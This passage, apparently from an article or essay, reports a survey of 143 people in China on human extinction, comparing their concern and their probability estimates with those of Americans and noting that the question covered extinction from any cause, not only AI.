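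That is plausible as an account of philosophy, but it may not describe what most Chinese people think about human extinction. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 143 people in China and expected them to be less worried than Americans, but 70 per cent said extinction would be bad, almost the same share as in the United States. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among Americans, although the difference could be due to chance. The question covered extinction from any cause, so respondents could have been worried about nuclear war, for example, and not about AI.
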